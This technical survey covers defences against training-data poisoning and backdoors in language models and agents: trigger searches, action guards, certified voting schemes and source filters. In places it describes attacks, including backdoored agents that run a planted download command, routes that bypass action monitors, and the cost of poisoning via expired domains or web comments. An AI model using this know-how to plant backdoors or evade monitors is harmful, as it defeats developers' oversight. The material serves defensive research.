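| Defence | What the developer needs | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Open-book rewriting | The training data, a trusted set and a trustworthy rewriting model | Search the finished model |
| ToxScreen's ranking | A test for the feared behaviour and a list that contains the trigger | Reject the model if many candidates jailbreak it |
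| Microsoft's scanner | The weights, memorised poison and a way to recognise harmful output | Try a method that does not rely on memorisation |
| Activation matching | The weights, a clean public model and prompts close to the trigger | Test more subjects, or limit what the model can do |

Removing part of a model is a poor substitute for finding the trigger. Hughes and colleagues deleted half of the attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, from models that complied with harmful requests. The average success rate fell from about 21% to 10%, but scores on a general knowledge test also fell by about a quarter. Deleting 90% of a model's components reduced its score on that test to chance and raised the negative-tone backdoor's success rate from 46% to between 61% and 81%.

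### Checking actions before they run

Searching an agent for a backdoor may be even harder. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) notes that the harm may appear only after several steps of planning and tool use, and its preliminary tests suggest that methods based on word probabilities do not transfer well to agents. But an agent must act to do most kinds of damage, so a developer can check each action without knowing the trigger or anything about the training data.

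The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) is a language model that reads the user's request, up to 20 earlier steps and the full details of the next action. It either allows the action or blocks it, which ends the task. If the guard crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer, the action does not run. The guard should come from a different supplier than the agent, since two copies of one poisoned model could share a backdoor.

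The check has to account for what the action would do. *AgentTrust* (2026) notes that a general content filter may judge a command to delete every file by the surrounding text and ignore that the deletion is irreversible. A sandbox, which limits the files and networks an agent can reach, reduces the damage when a check is wrong.

In the backdoored agents that Hu and colleagues trained, the planted command downloads a program that the attacker can replace at any time, so a guard that reads only the command cannot tell what the program will do. Blocking all such commands would also stop legitimate software installation. Restricting downloads to approved servers would stop the attack while still allowing most legitimate work.

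A check also works only on actions it can observe. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent can affect a computer and compares eight arrangements of controls. Five of the routes bypass every arrangement except monitoring in the kernel, the core of the operating system. One is a program that keeps running in the background after an approved command has finished. Kernel monitoring covers almost every route but does not record the content of what the agent sends. A gateway in front of the agent's tools can read that content but misses other routes, so it makes sense to use both. Toyoda and colleagues tested only four of the 15 routes and worked out the results for the rest from the designs.

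The developer's response to a block matters as much as the check's accuracy. Suppose a check stops 95% of harmful commands and its mistakes are independent. If the agent keeps running after a block, an attacker whose trigger produces 32 such commands has an 81% chance of getting at least one through. If the developer shuts the agent down at the first block, that chance falls to 5%. The mistakes may not be independent in practice, because a check that misses a fixed command once will probably miss it again.

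Action checks do little against a backdoor that only changes what a model writes, such as biased advice or a subtle flaw in code that a person later installs. But when a check blocks a harmful command, the developer has a known behaviour and an input that probably contains the trigger. The developer can then apply ToxScreen's ranking to just the words in that input instead of the whole vocabulary.

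## Training many models on separate parts of the data and taking a vote

Unlike filtering, rewriting and trigger searches, voting defences do not depend on the poison having a particular feature, such as odd wording or a trigger that a search can find. The developer divides the training data into many parts, trains a separate model on each part and has the models vote on every answer. A small amount of poison can reach only a few of the models, so the developer can calculate a certificate, which is a proof that a prediction cannot change unless the attacker corrupts more than a stated amount of data.

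### How the vote gives a guarantee

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced the standard method for classifiers. It has three steps:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k parts. The rule uses only the example itself, so adding or removing other examples never moves it to another part.
2. The developer trains one model on each part, fixing the order of the examples and all random choices so that the same data always produces the same model.
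3. Each model votes on a new input, and the label with the most votes wins. If two labels tie, the one with the lower number wins.

Inserting or removing one example changes one part, and therefore at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the leading label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the leader has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result is safe against m insertions or removals, where

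m = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

Here t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if the leader would, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose 250 models classify a photograph, and 150 vote for "parrot", 80 for "dog" and 20 for other labels. If 35 votes moved from "parrot" to "dog", each label would have 115, so the result withstands 35 changes if "parrot" wins ties and 34 if "dog" does. Editing an example counts as two changes, because it removes the original and inserts a new version that may belong to a different part. The result therefore withstands only 17 edits.

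The proof assumes that one poisoned example gives the attacker full control of a model's vote, so the guarantee holds whatever the attacker's aim. For a targeted attack, the developer checks the vote's lead on the targeted input. Untargeted poisoning cannot push test accuracy below the share of test inputs that the vote gets right with a large enough lead. Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data.

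The developer doesn't need clean data to use the certificate. If the vote on possibly poisoned data can withstand 35 changes, and the attacker made no more than 35, clean data would have given the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, because the certificate shows only that the poison did not change it.

### Accuracy and Finite Aggregation

More parts allow a larger lead in the vote, but each model then learns from less data. Levine and Feizi's method works well on handwritten digits, which are easy to learn. With 1,200 parts, each model trained on about 50 digits and classified 77% of the test digits correctly, while the vote classified 96% correctly. On the photographs in CIFAR-10, which are harder to learn, the vote's accuracy fell from 70% with 50 parts to 56% with 250.

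Finite Aggregation improves the certificate without giving each model less data. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, split the data into k × d small pieces and train k × d models, each on d of the pieces. Every example is used to train d models, but each model still trains on about 1/k of the data.

The improvement comes from checking how those d models vote. Suppose an example reaches four models, of which two vote "parrot", one "dog" and one "cat". An attacker who turned all four votes to "dog" would narrow the gap between "parrot" and "dog" by two for each "parrot" vote, one for the "cat" vote and nothing for the existing "dog" vote. The total is five, whereas a calculation that ignored the actual votes would have to assume eight. The certificate adds up these totals for the most damaging pieces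 the attacker could choose.

The table compares the two methods. "Certified" is the share of test images that the vote labels correctly and that provably keep their label after the stated number of insertions or removals.

| Images | Parts (k) | Accuracy without poison (Deep Partition / Finite) | Changes | Certified, Deep Partition | Certified, Finite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.8% / 95.9% | 100 | 92.1% | 93.0% |
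| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.8% / 95.9% | 300 | 77.1% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% / 70.4% | 10 | 46.4% | 50.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.8% / 55.9% | 20 | 34.0% | 37.6% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 88.8% / 88.6% | 10 | 74.2% | 76.3% |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.6% / 55.4% | 15 | 30.2% | 35.0% |

Finite Aggregation certified up to five points more in these tests, but it needed 16 times as many models on CIFAR-10 with 250 parts and 32 times as many in the other rows. A developer who can afford that much computing might gain more by collecting additional clean data.

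Wang and Feizi measured the loss of accuracy on a harder task, sorting 1.28 million small photographs into 1,000 categories. A single model got 52.5% right, a vote of three models got 35.9%, and a vote of 16 models got only 18.3%. Even a unanimous vote of 16 would withstand at most eight changes. Training the voting models took less time than training the single model, because the researchers made each voter smaller, so the main drawback was lower accuracy. Accuracy fell less on coarser tasks. When the researchers counted an answer as correct if the right category was in the top 100, it fell from 97.0% to 83.2%.

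The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change only labels, because each model can then learn from all the images without their labels and the developer has to split only the labels. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi reached 89.0% accuracy and certified half the test images against 392 false labels. Their best result against arbitrary changes was nine insertions or removals, at 70.2% accuracy. This version suits a developer who trusts the text but not the people labelling it. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) goes further by using information from inside the models to measure how robust such a vote is in the worst case.

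### Counting sources instead of examples

A certificate that covers 35 corrupted examples gives little protection when one compromised website can supply thousands. If a website's 5,000 pages are spread over 250 parts, each part gets about 20 of them, and whoever controls the site can influence every model's vote.

The developer can avoid this by assigning whole sources to parts, using the name of the website or labelling firm instead of the content of each example. A corrupted source can then change only one vote, however much data it supplies or alters, so the formula for m now gives a number of sources. In the parrot example, the vote would withstand 35 corrupted websites (or 34, depending on the tie rule). The proof covers any set of 35 websites, so it holds even against a flexible-set attacker who reads all the data before choosing which sources to corrupt.

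*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in federated learning, where phones or organisations train a shared model without handing over their data. Cao and colleagues assigned each participant to a group using its user ID, trained one model per group and had the models vote. With 1,000 participants in 500 groups, they certified 81% accuracy on handwritten digits even if 100 participants, holding about 6,000 of the 60,000 training digits, were malicious. By contrast, Levine and Feizi's best certificate guaranteed the predictions for half the test digits against up to 509 insertions or removals of training digits.

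Cao and colleagues did not test the method on websites or labelling firms, but the same proof applies, because a participant in federated learning can do at least as much harm as a supplier of data. Participants can send the server false model updates as well as train on false data.

Real sources vary far more in size than the participants in that test. If Olmo 3's developers trained a separate model on each of their six pretraining sources, a unanimous vote would withstand two or three corrupted sources. But the model trained on Wikipedia and Wikibooks would learn from only about 2.4 billion tokens, and its vote would count as much as that of the model trained on Common Crawl's 4.5 trillion. Dividing Common Crawl by website would make the parts more even in size, but would not protect against someone who broke into the archive.

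A developer can also spread a large source over several parts and count it as several votes. If source i reaches tᵢ parts, the result is safe as long as the tᵢ of the corrupted sources total at most m. With m = 35, the vote could withstand the corruption of three labelling firms that each reach ten parts, plus five websites that each reach one.

Models can also disagree when nobody has attacked them, because their sources differ in content. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) describes one group of participants with pictures of only the first two categories and another with pictures of only the next two. The first group's model must misclassify any picture from the third category, and the vote may be a tie. When participants' data differ this much, the certificates vary greatly from one random grouping to the next.

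Nakada and colleagues therefore put participants with different kinds of data in the same group. Each participant briefly trains a copy of the starting model, and the server uses the resulting changes to work out which participants have similar data. It then spreads similar participants across groups. In tests on images, this tolerated nearly twice as many malicious participants as random grouping.

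A malicious participant could exploit this grouping by sending a misleading first update that changes where the server puts honest participants, which would alter more than one group. Levine and Feizi's proof rules this out by requiring that each example's place depend only on that example. A developer could keep the benefit by sorting sources by language or subject in advance, using records the sources cannot alter, and then assigning each source by name within its category.

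Counting sources also helps little if new ones are easy to obtain. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) raises this objection to FLCert, because an attacker can easily add many fake participants. Likewise, 36 expired domains could defeat a certificate that covers 35 websites. One answer is to confine all easily obtained sources to, say, 25 of the 250 parts. An attacker could then add any number of them and still change at most 25 votes, so when m is 35, the certificate would still hold with up to ten more corrupted sources elsewhere.

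### Certificates based on dates

An attacker can create more accounts and websites but cannot publish text in the past. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, use this limit to give a guarantee that holds for any number of poisoned examples. They measure an attack by its earliness (how long before the end of data collection it began) and its duration (the time from the first poisoned example to the last).

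In their method, the developer trains a new model each month on recent data and takes a vote among the latest models. Suppose there are 24 models, each trained on a single month's data. An attack that began in the last eight months can affect only the eight newest. The answer is safe if the leading label among the other 16 is at least eight votes ahead, for example 12 to 4, or at least nine ahead if its rival would win a tie.

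The same reasoning applies to an attack that has ended. Six months of poisoned data can affect at most six of these models. If each model learned from three months of data, the attack could affect eight, because the same poisoned month could be in the data of more than one model.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017, which the models sorted into 41 categories. With 24 monthly models, they certified a sizable share of the test headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The vote lost little accuracy because the news changes quickly. A single model trained on the latest month got 54.1% right, slightly more than one trained on the latest 12 months (53.2%). Language-model pretraining benefits much more from extra data, so a model trained on one month of text would probably be much worse.

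The guarantee depends on dates that the attacker cannot set. A website owner can backdate an article, so the developer should use the date the crawler first copied it. For image lists such as LAION-5B, the developer should use the date it downloaded each image, because the image at a listed address can change. An attack can also last longer than the guarantee covers. The Pravda network was publishing in both 2024 and 2025, longer than any attack certified in the main test.

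### The lethal dose conjecture

The certificates above apply to one kind of defence. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture a limit for any defence. If the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to answer a question correctly, then no defence using N examples can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. The attacker may both insert and remove examples.

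They prove this for three simplified tasks. In one, the learner already knows which examples belong together and only has to learn each group's name. With 100 groups, it needs on the order of 100 labelled examples. If the training set has 10,000 examples, each group has about 100. An attacker can make two groups' names impossible to tell apart by swapping the labels on half the examples in each, which takes about 100 edits. This matches N/n, which is 10,000 ÷ 100 = 100.

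If the conjecture is true, voting is close to the best possible defence. If training a good model takes n examples, a developer with N examples can split them into N/n parts, and the vote will tolerate poisoning in a fixed fraction of those parts. A learner that needs fewer examples therefore allows more parts. Wang and colleagues altered the training images in varied ways, which helps a model learn from fewer of them. This roughly doubled the number of poisoned examples their vote could withstand on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on traffic signs, at similar accuracy.

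The conjecture deals with one input at a time, which suits targeted attacks. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates the damage from untargeted poisoning, because the examples that corrupt the answer to one input may not affect the answer to another.

The conjecture is consistent with the finding that about 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor in a language model, however large the corpus. It concerns the most poison that the best defence can tolerate, which should grow with the corpus if N/n does. Ordinary training can fall short of that limit because it produces a single model that learns from all the poison, and extra clean data need not protect that model.

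With voting, the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs could grow with the corpus. If each of 250 models needs 250 poisoned documents to learn a backdoor, and the assignment rule spreads documents evenly, the attacker needs about 62,500 to corrupt them all. Doubling the corpus would allow twice as many parts of the same size and raise that figure to 125,000. A certificate must assume that one document is enough to corrupt a model, so this estimate is not a certificate. The estimate also assumes that the assignment rule is secret, because an attacker who knew it could aim documents at only a bare majority of the parts.

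Wang and Feizi's photograph tests support this reasoning on a small scale. With 32 poisoned images, well beyond the certified limit of eight, a backdoor worked on 70% of triggered images for a single model but on 23% for a vote of 16 models. With 1,281 poisoned images and a fainter, one-pixel trigger, voting reduced the rate from 67% to 0.4%. But with 384 poisoned images and the first, more visible trigger, voting reduced it only from 98% to 97%.

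The conjecture also suggests that obscure facts are the easiest to corrupt. If one document in a million contains a fact, a learner needs about a million documents to find it. A corpus of a billion documents would then tolerate only about a thousand poisoned ones, roughly the number of honest documents that mention the fact.

### Attempts with language models

The voting method used for classifiers can't be applied directly to written answers. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, explain that each token depends on the ones before it, so a certificate for the tenth token is worthless if an attacker can change the third. There are also so many possible answers that models voting on whole sentences may all choose different wording, leaving no clear winner. Voting on one token at a time avoids this, but every model must finish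 each token before any of them can start the next.

Ghitu and Wicker offer two guarantees. Stability means that the attacker cannot change any token in the answer. Validity means only that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful answer. Validity is easier to prove because the harmful text has to overtake every other option.

Their largest test was on choosing which software tool an agent should use. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts of 100 each and trained a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each part. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent choose a different valid tool. On one graphics card, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running all 500 models in parallel would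 remove the delay but would require far more hardware.

Certificates for open-ended answers were much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker trained models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on preference labels divided into 20 parts. With the standard vote, they could guarantee that an average of about six tokens would stay the same if an attacker changed one label, and less than one token if the attacker changed nine. Voting worked better than these guarantees imply against an actual attack that poisoned 10% of the labels. The highest attack success rate in their tests fell from 48.9% to 5.7%.

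These guarantees cover only the data used for fine-tuning or preference training. All the voters started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted in pretraining could be in every one of them. Covering pretraining would require pretraining each voter separately on its own part of the data. If Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens were divided into 250 equal parts, each part would have about 24 billion tokens, enough for a model of roughly 1.2 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. The developer would have to run all 250 models to generate each token of an answer, and they would probably still be much less capable than one large model trained on everything.

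Voting is more practical for the narrow decisions made during training, such as which of two answers is better. A developer could split the labels into 20 parts, keeping each labeller's work in a single part, then train a small reward model on each part and have the models vote on every pair of answers. A verdict of 16 to 4 would withstand five dishonest labellers, however many labels each had falsified. The guarantee would apply to each verdict but not to a chatbot trained on all of them, since some verdicts would have narrower margins.

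## Comparing sources with one another to find the corrupt minority

A vote among separately trained models limits what a corrupt source can do, but each model learns from only part of the data. A developer could instead find the corrupt sources, discard them and train one model on the rest. Konstantinov and colleagues use this approach to prove that learning can succeed when fewer than half the sources are corrupt. The developer needs no trusted set, because honest sources resemble one another. However, the proof relies on assumptions that often fail for real training data.

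### Why merged data has a limit

Suppose ten firms each supply 10,000 labelled examples and two of the firms are corrupt. One question makes up 12.5% of the honest data, so the eight honest firms label it about 10,000 times. The corrupt firms use half of their combined 20,000 examples to submit the same question with the opposite label. Once the developer merges the files, both answers are equally common, and nothing in the merged data shows which is true. A model that learns the wrong answer errs on 12.5% of inputs. The two answers would still be equally common if every firm supplied a hundred times as much data.

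Konstantinov and colleagues use this construction to prove a limit for any method that merges the sources first. If α is the share of sources that are corrupt, an attacker can in the worst case cause an error above α/(8(1 − α)) with a probability of more than 5%. For two corrupt sources out of ten, that is 0.2/(8 × 0.8), or about 3.1%, however much data there is. The example shows that the damage can be greater than this bound. Kearns and Li showed in 1993 that an attacker who controls a random share α of the examples in a single dataset can force an error of α/(1 − α), which is 25% when α is 20%.

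A learner can reduce this limit by answering disputed questions at random, because it is then wrong only half the time, whichever answer is true. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) gives a method that halves the 1993 limit, to 12.5% in this case, using a reasonable amount of data. If the attacker can see all the examples before choosing which 20% to corrupt, the best achievable error is 40% with fixed answers and 30% with random ones. It falls to 20% if the developer also has trustworthy inputs, even unlabeled ones. More data does not bring any of these limits to zero.

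### How the comparison works

Konstantinov and colleagues avoid the limit by keeping track of which source supplied each example. They measure how much two sources differ by their discrepancy:

d(i, j) = the largest value of |Lᵢ(h) − Lⱼ(h)| for any allowed model h

Here Lᵢ(h) is the average loss of model h on source i. Suppose one model gets 10% of the first firm's labels wrong and 12% of the second's, while another gets 30% and 45% wrong. The second model's error rates differ by 15 percentage points, so the discrepancy is at least 15 points.

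A developer can't test every possible model, but can estimate the discrepancy by training just one. *FLEA* (Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) describes the standard method for two-class problems. The developer reverses the labels in the second source, merges it with the first and trains a classifier on the result. To do well, the classifier has to agree with the first source's labels and disagree with the second's original labels. If the sources are the same size and the classifier's error on the merged data is e, the gap between its error rates on the two original sources is 1 − 2e. For example, an error of 45% means a gap of 10 percentage points.

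The filter then has three steps:

1. Calculate the discrepancy between every pair of sources.
2. Keep a source if its discrepancy with at least half of the others is below a threshold.
3. Merge the sources that remain and train a model on them in the usual way.

The threshold depends on sampling error. Let s be the largest possible gap between any allowed model's average loss on an honest source and its true average loss. This gap shrinks as the source grows. A model's average losses on two honest sources can differ by at most 2s, so a threshold of 2s keeps all the honest sources.

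If a majority of ten sources are honest, at most four are corrupt. To pass the filter, a source must be close to at least five others. If the source is corrupt, at most three of those five can also be corrupt, so at least two are honest. For any model, the corrupt source's average loss is then within 2s of an honest source's, and so within 3s of the true value. A corrupt source can therefore pass only if it barely changes the average loss of any model the developer might choose. The developer doesn't need to know how many sources are corrupt.

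### What the guarantee is worth

With k honest sources of m examples each, the error above that of the best possible model is roughly

1/√(km) + α/√m

against a fixed-set attacker, ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term is the error from learning on all the honest data, and the second is the harm from corrupt sources that pass the filter. With two corrupt sources out of ten and 10,000 examples each, the total is 1/√80,000 + 0.2/√10,000, or about 0.0055. One honest source alone would give 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The table gives the results for other numbers of corrupt sources.

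| Corrupt sources out of ten | Comparing sources | One honest source alone | Worst case for merging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0032 | 0.01 | No floor |
| 1 | 0.0043 | 0.01 | At least 0.014 |
| 2 | 0.0055 | 0.01 | At least 0.031 |
| 3 | 0.0068 | 0.01 | At least 0.054 |
| 4 | 0.0081 | 0.01 | At least 0.083 |

An honest firm would therefore do better by sharing data with the others than by training alone, even if four of the ten were corrupt. The guarantee is weaker against a flexible-set attacker because the second term becomes α^(1/4)/√m. This raises the total for two corrupt sources to about 0.0102, which is no better than training on one honest source. Konstantinov and colleagues think this weakness comes from their method of proof.

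The constants matter a lot at this scale. For a guarantee that holds with 95% probability, their full formula for two-class problems gives an error of at least 6.5% for these ten sources, before allowing for the complexity of the model. That is higher than the 3.1% floor for merging. With a million examples from each source, the 6.5% would fall to 0.65%, while the floor would stay at 3.1%.

### Why more sources cannot replace more data from each

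Adding sources does not help in the same way. Suppose 200 of 1,000 sources are corrupt, each source has 10,000 examples, and one kind of input appears once in 100,000 honest examples. Only about 76 of the 800 honest sources will contain that input. The attacker copies those 76 sources, reverses the label on the rare input, and fills its other sources with ordinary, correct examples. The developer now has 76 sources for each label and no way to choose between them. With a million sources, both counts would grow equally.

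If each source instead supplied a million examples, nearly all 800 honest sources would contain the rare input and outnumber the 200 corrupt ones. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an attacker can cause an error above α/(8m) however many sources there are, again with a probability of more than 5%.

This lower bound is far below the α/√m in their guarantee, so it leaves open how much data each source needs. Jain and Orlitsky (2020), in *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches*, offer evidence from the related problem of estimating how often different values occur. In that problem, no method can always get the error below about α/√m, however many batches it has, and Jain and Orlitsky's method comes close to that limit.

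The limit is a serious problem for web data, because many websites have only a few pages. A developer could combine small sites into groups, but the theorem counts a whole group as corrupt if any site in it is. If 1% of sites are corrupt and each group has 100 sites, about 63% of groups will contain a corrupt site. Most of the data would still be honest, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

### A test on census data

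Iofinova and colleagues tested source filters on US census records, treating 51 states and territories as separate sources with up to 10,000 people each. They corrupted between 5 and 25 of the sources in ten ways, such as reversing labels or shuffling people's recorded gender. The table shows each method's accuracy under the type of corruption that lowered it most.

| Corrupt sources out of 51 | No filter | Konstantinov and colleagues' filter | Vote among models | FLEA | Honest sources only |
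|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74.4% | 74.3% | 74.9% | 75.4% | 75.2% |
| 10 | 73.7% | 73.7% | 74.3% | 75.4% | 75.2% |
| 15 | 72.9% | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 75.3% |
| 20 | 71.2% | 71.2% | 71.9% | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| 25 | 58.2% | 58.2% | 65.8% | 74.0% | 75.1% |

The 2020 filter made almost no difference. It removes a source only when sampling error cannot explain the discrepancy, and its threshold is very cautious, at 7.3 points or more for ten sources of 10,000 examples.

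FLEA ranks the sources instead of using a fixed threshold. It compares each source with all 51 sources, including itself, and uses the 26th-smallest difference as that source's score. It then keeps the 26 sources with the lowest scores. A corrupt source gets a high score because at most 25 sources are corrupt, so its 26 closest sources must include an honest one. FLEA did slightly worse with 25 corrupt sources, probably because natural differences between honest states made corrupt and honest sources harder to separate.

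The ranking always discards about half the sources, so with five corrupt sources FLEA threw away at least 20 honest ones. That did no harm to a simple classifier with plenty of data, but it could be a heavy loss for a language model. The attacks were also general, not designed to get past FLEA.

Comparing every pair also takes much more computation as the number of sources grows. The 51 sources make 1,275 pairs, and FLEA trains two classifiers for each. A million websites would make about 500 billion pairs. Large neural networks are also hard to use for the comparison because they can memorise almost any set of labels. Such a network could fit one source and the reversed labels of another perfectly, so even two honest sources would seem completely different. A developer would probably have to compare sources with a small classifier, which might not detect everything that would affect the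 large model.

### Honest sources that differ

The theorem assumes that all honest sources draw their examples from the same distribution. Suppose nine firms label English answers and a tenth labels Icelandic ones. A model that is good at English but guesses in Icelandic might get 10% of each English firm's labels wrong and 50% of the Icelandic firm's. The discrepancy between the Icelandic firm and each of the others would then be at least 40 points, so the filter would reject an honest firm and the model would lose its Icelandic data.

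Iofinova and colleagues extend the guarantee to honest sources that differ slightly, but this adds an error proportional to the difference, which more data does not remove. Differences between sources make learning harder even when all the sources are honest. In *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026) study learners that share data among several sources to produce a classifier for each. They prove that halving the error takes these learners about four times as much data, whereas a learner that treats each source separately can need only twice as much.

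Comparing sources only with others in the same language would help the Icelandic firm, but it requires a majority of honest sources in every language. That may be hardest to ensure in languages with little text online, which Graf and colleagues consider especially exposed. If a developer counted each of the Pravda network's 190 or more websites as a separate source, those websites could outnumber the honest news sites in such a language, and the filter would then discard the honest ones.

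A trusted reference set removes the need for an honest majority. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2019) compares each source with the reference set and gives more weight to similar sources. A setting controls the trade-off between favouring those sources and using as many sources as possible. At one extreme the developer gives all the data equal weight, and at the other the developer trains only on the reference set. The developer would need reference data in Icelandic as well as English, but a small sample in each language is much easier to check than the sources themselves.

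Developers who pay for labels have the simpler option of assigning items to firms at random. All the firms then receive the same mixture of languages and subjects, so honest firms should produce similar data. This also costs less than majority voting, because 100,000 items need 100,000 labels, compared with 500,000 if five people judge each item.

Random assignment does not protect against firms that fail together. If each of ten firms has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least five are corrupt is about 0.16%. If five of them store their labels with the same contractor, and an intruder has a 10% chance of breaking into it, the chance that at least five are corrupt rises to at least 10%. The filter could then keep the corrupt firms and reject the honest ones, which would be worse than not filtering.

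### Rare triggers and chosen targets

Discrepancy measures average loss, so a corrupt source can pass if it poisons only a few examples. Suppose two of the ten firms each plant a backdoor in 125 of their 10,000 examples. This changes any model's average loss on either firm's data by at most 1.25 points, well below the 7.3-point threshold. Together the firms supply 250 poisoned examples, the number that Souly and colleagues needed for a simple backdoor in pretraining. The theorem still holds, because it limits only the average error.

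FLEA partly addresses this weakness by also comparing how sources affect the gap between how often a model makes positive predictions for men and for women. With ten corrupt census sources and no filter, accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with honest sources alone, but the worst fairness score fell from 99.6 to 87.0. FLEA restored it to 99.5. Developers can add a similar measure for any harm they can specify, but they can't do this for a trigger they don't know about.

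Targeted attacks are harder to resist than attacks on average accuracy. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who knows which input the model will face and can replace a share η of the merged training examples. The paper proves that if one of the allowed models makes no mistakes on clean data, the lowest achievable error is proportional to d × η. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the allowed models can label in every possible combination.

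The factor d appears because the attacker can concentrate on one subject. If the data is divided evenly among ten unrelated subjects, an attacker who controls 1% of all the examples can put them all in one subject and corrupt 10% of its data.

The limit is worse when even the best model makes mistakes. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) show in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that the unavoidable extra error is about √(d × η), ignoring constants and logarithms. With d = 10 and η = 1%, that is about 32%, compared with 10% when the best model makes no mistakes. More data does not reduce it. Only a learner that makes some random choices can reach this limit, and it can do so even if the attacker knows those choices in advance.

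These two results assume the attacker can corrupt examples anywhere in the merged data, so they do not rule out a better defence that compares sources. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2018), in *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering*, study an attacker who controls whole sources. They prove that this attacker can always increase the chance of a mistake on a chosen input by an amount proportional to its share of the sources, as long as there was already some chance of one. Under their formula, an attacker with two of ten sources could raise a 20% chance to at least 21.6%.

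That guaranteed increase is small, but the attacker can achieve it without false labels if the honest labels contain no errors. It can draw examples from the honest distribution and submit the ones most likely to lead to the mistake. Checking individual labels would not expose the attack, because every label is correct.

A developer could look for targeted poisoning by comparing the sources one subject at a time. If each firm's 10,000 labels cover 100 subjects equally, there are only 100 labels per subject, and the typical sampling error rises from about 1 point to 10. Comparing every pair of ten firms on 100 subjects also takes 4,500 comparisons, so some honest firms will look suspicious by chance. Checking by subject is practical for a few sensitive subjects where the developer can collect more labels, but not for every subject an attacker might choose.

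### Keeping sources separate during training

The developer can also limit each source's influence without deciding which to discard. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) proposes source-based learning. At each training step, the developer computes a separate gradient for each source, which is the direction that source's data would move the model's parameters. The developer then combines these gradients with a method that resists extreme values, such as a median.

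Suppose eight honest sources would increase a parameter by about 1 and two corrupt ones would reduce it by 50. Averaging these changes would reduce the parameter by about 9.2, while taking the median would still increase it by about 1. A corrupt source cannot gain influence by supplying more data, because each source contributes one gradient. With many parameters, Hoang uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients.

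A robust average can still fail in a large model. Hoang analysed linear and logistic regression with a separate gradient for every example. An attacker can usually make training stop at any model they choose when the number of parameters is at least 169 × (H/P)², where H and P are the numbers of honest and poisoned examples. The proof also assumes random honest inputs and a large enough honest dataset. With 100 honest examples for each poisoned one, the threshold is about 1.7 million parameters. At that size, the gradients from honest examples point in nearly unrelated directions and largely cancel out, while the attacker can make all the poisoned gradients point the same way.

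Combining gradients by source should help, because a gradient from thousands of honest examples is much less noisy than one from a single example. Hoang conjectures that the number of parameters needed for the attack to work rises in proportion to the number of examples per source. With eight honest and two corrupt sources of 10,000 examples each, that number would rise from about 16 to about 160,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Language models with billions of parameters are still far above this threshold, but Hoang's theorem does not cover neural networks.

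Hoang also warns that differences between honest sources make this method more vulnerable. A median could block a backdoor if only two of ten sources contain the trigger, because training on the other eight would not move the parameters involved toward the backdoor. But if only one source contains Icelandic, the median could stop the model from learning Icelandic for the same reason.

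## Choosing which sources to harden with a limited budget

Few developers can afford every defence for every source, so they have to decide which sources to harden. Hardening a source means making its data more difficult to corrupt or making corruption easier to detect. The table compares the main cases.

| Source | Who can reach it | Cost of reaching it | Poison needed | Harm | Best-tested defence and what it misses |
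|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expired domains in image lists | Anyone who buys the domains | $60 a year for about 41,000 images | 1,000 images per target | Wrong label on six of ten target pictures | Hashes. They miss images that were malicious from the start |
| Comments on web pages | Anyone who can post | About 6,300 comments | 250 documents | Gibberish after a trigger | Rewriting pages. It misses false claims in ordinary language |
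| Web pages that train an agent | Website owners | Not measured | About 500,000 documents | Agent writes the attacker's command in 51% of single tries | Checking actions. It misses bad advice and subtle flaws in code |
| Websites supporting Poison Fountain | Owners who join | Little or nothing | Unknown | Not measured | Blocking known addresses. It misses supporters' own sites |
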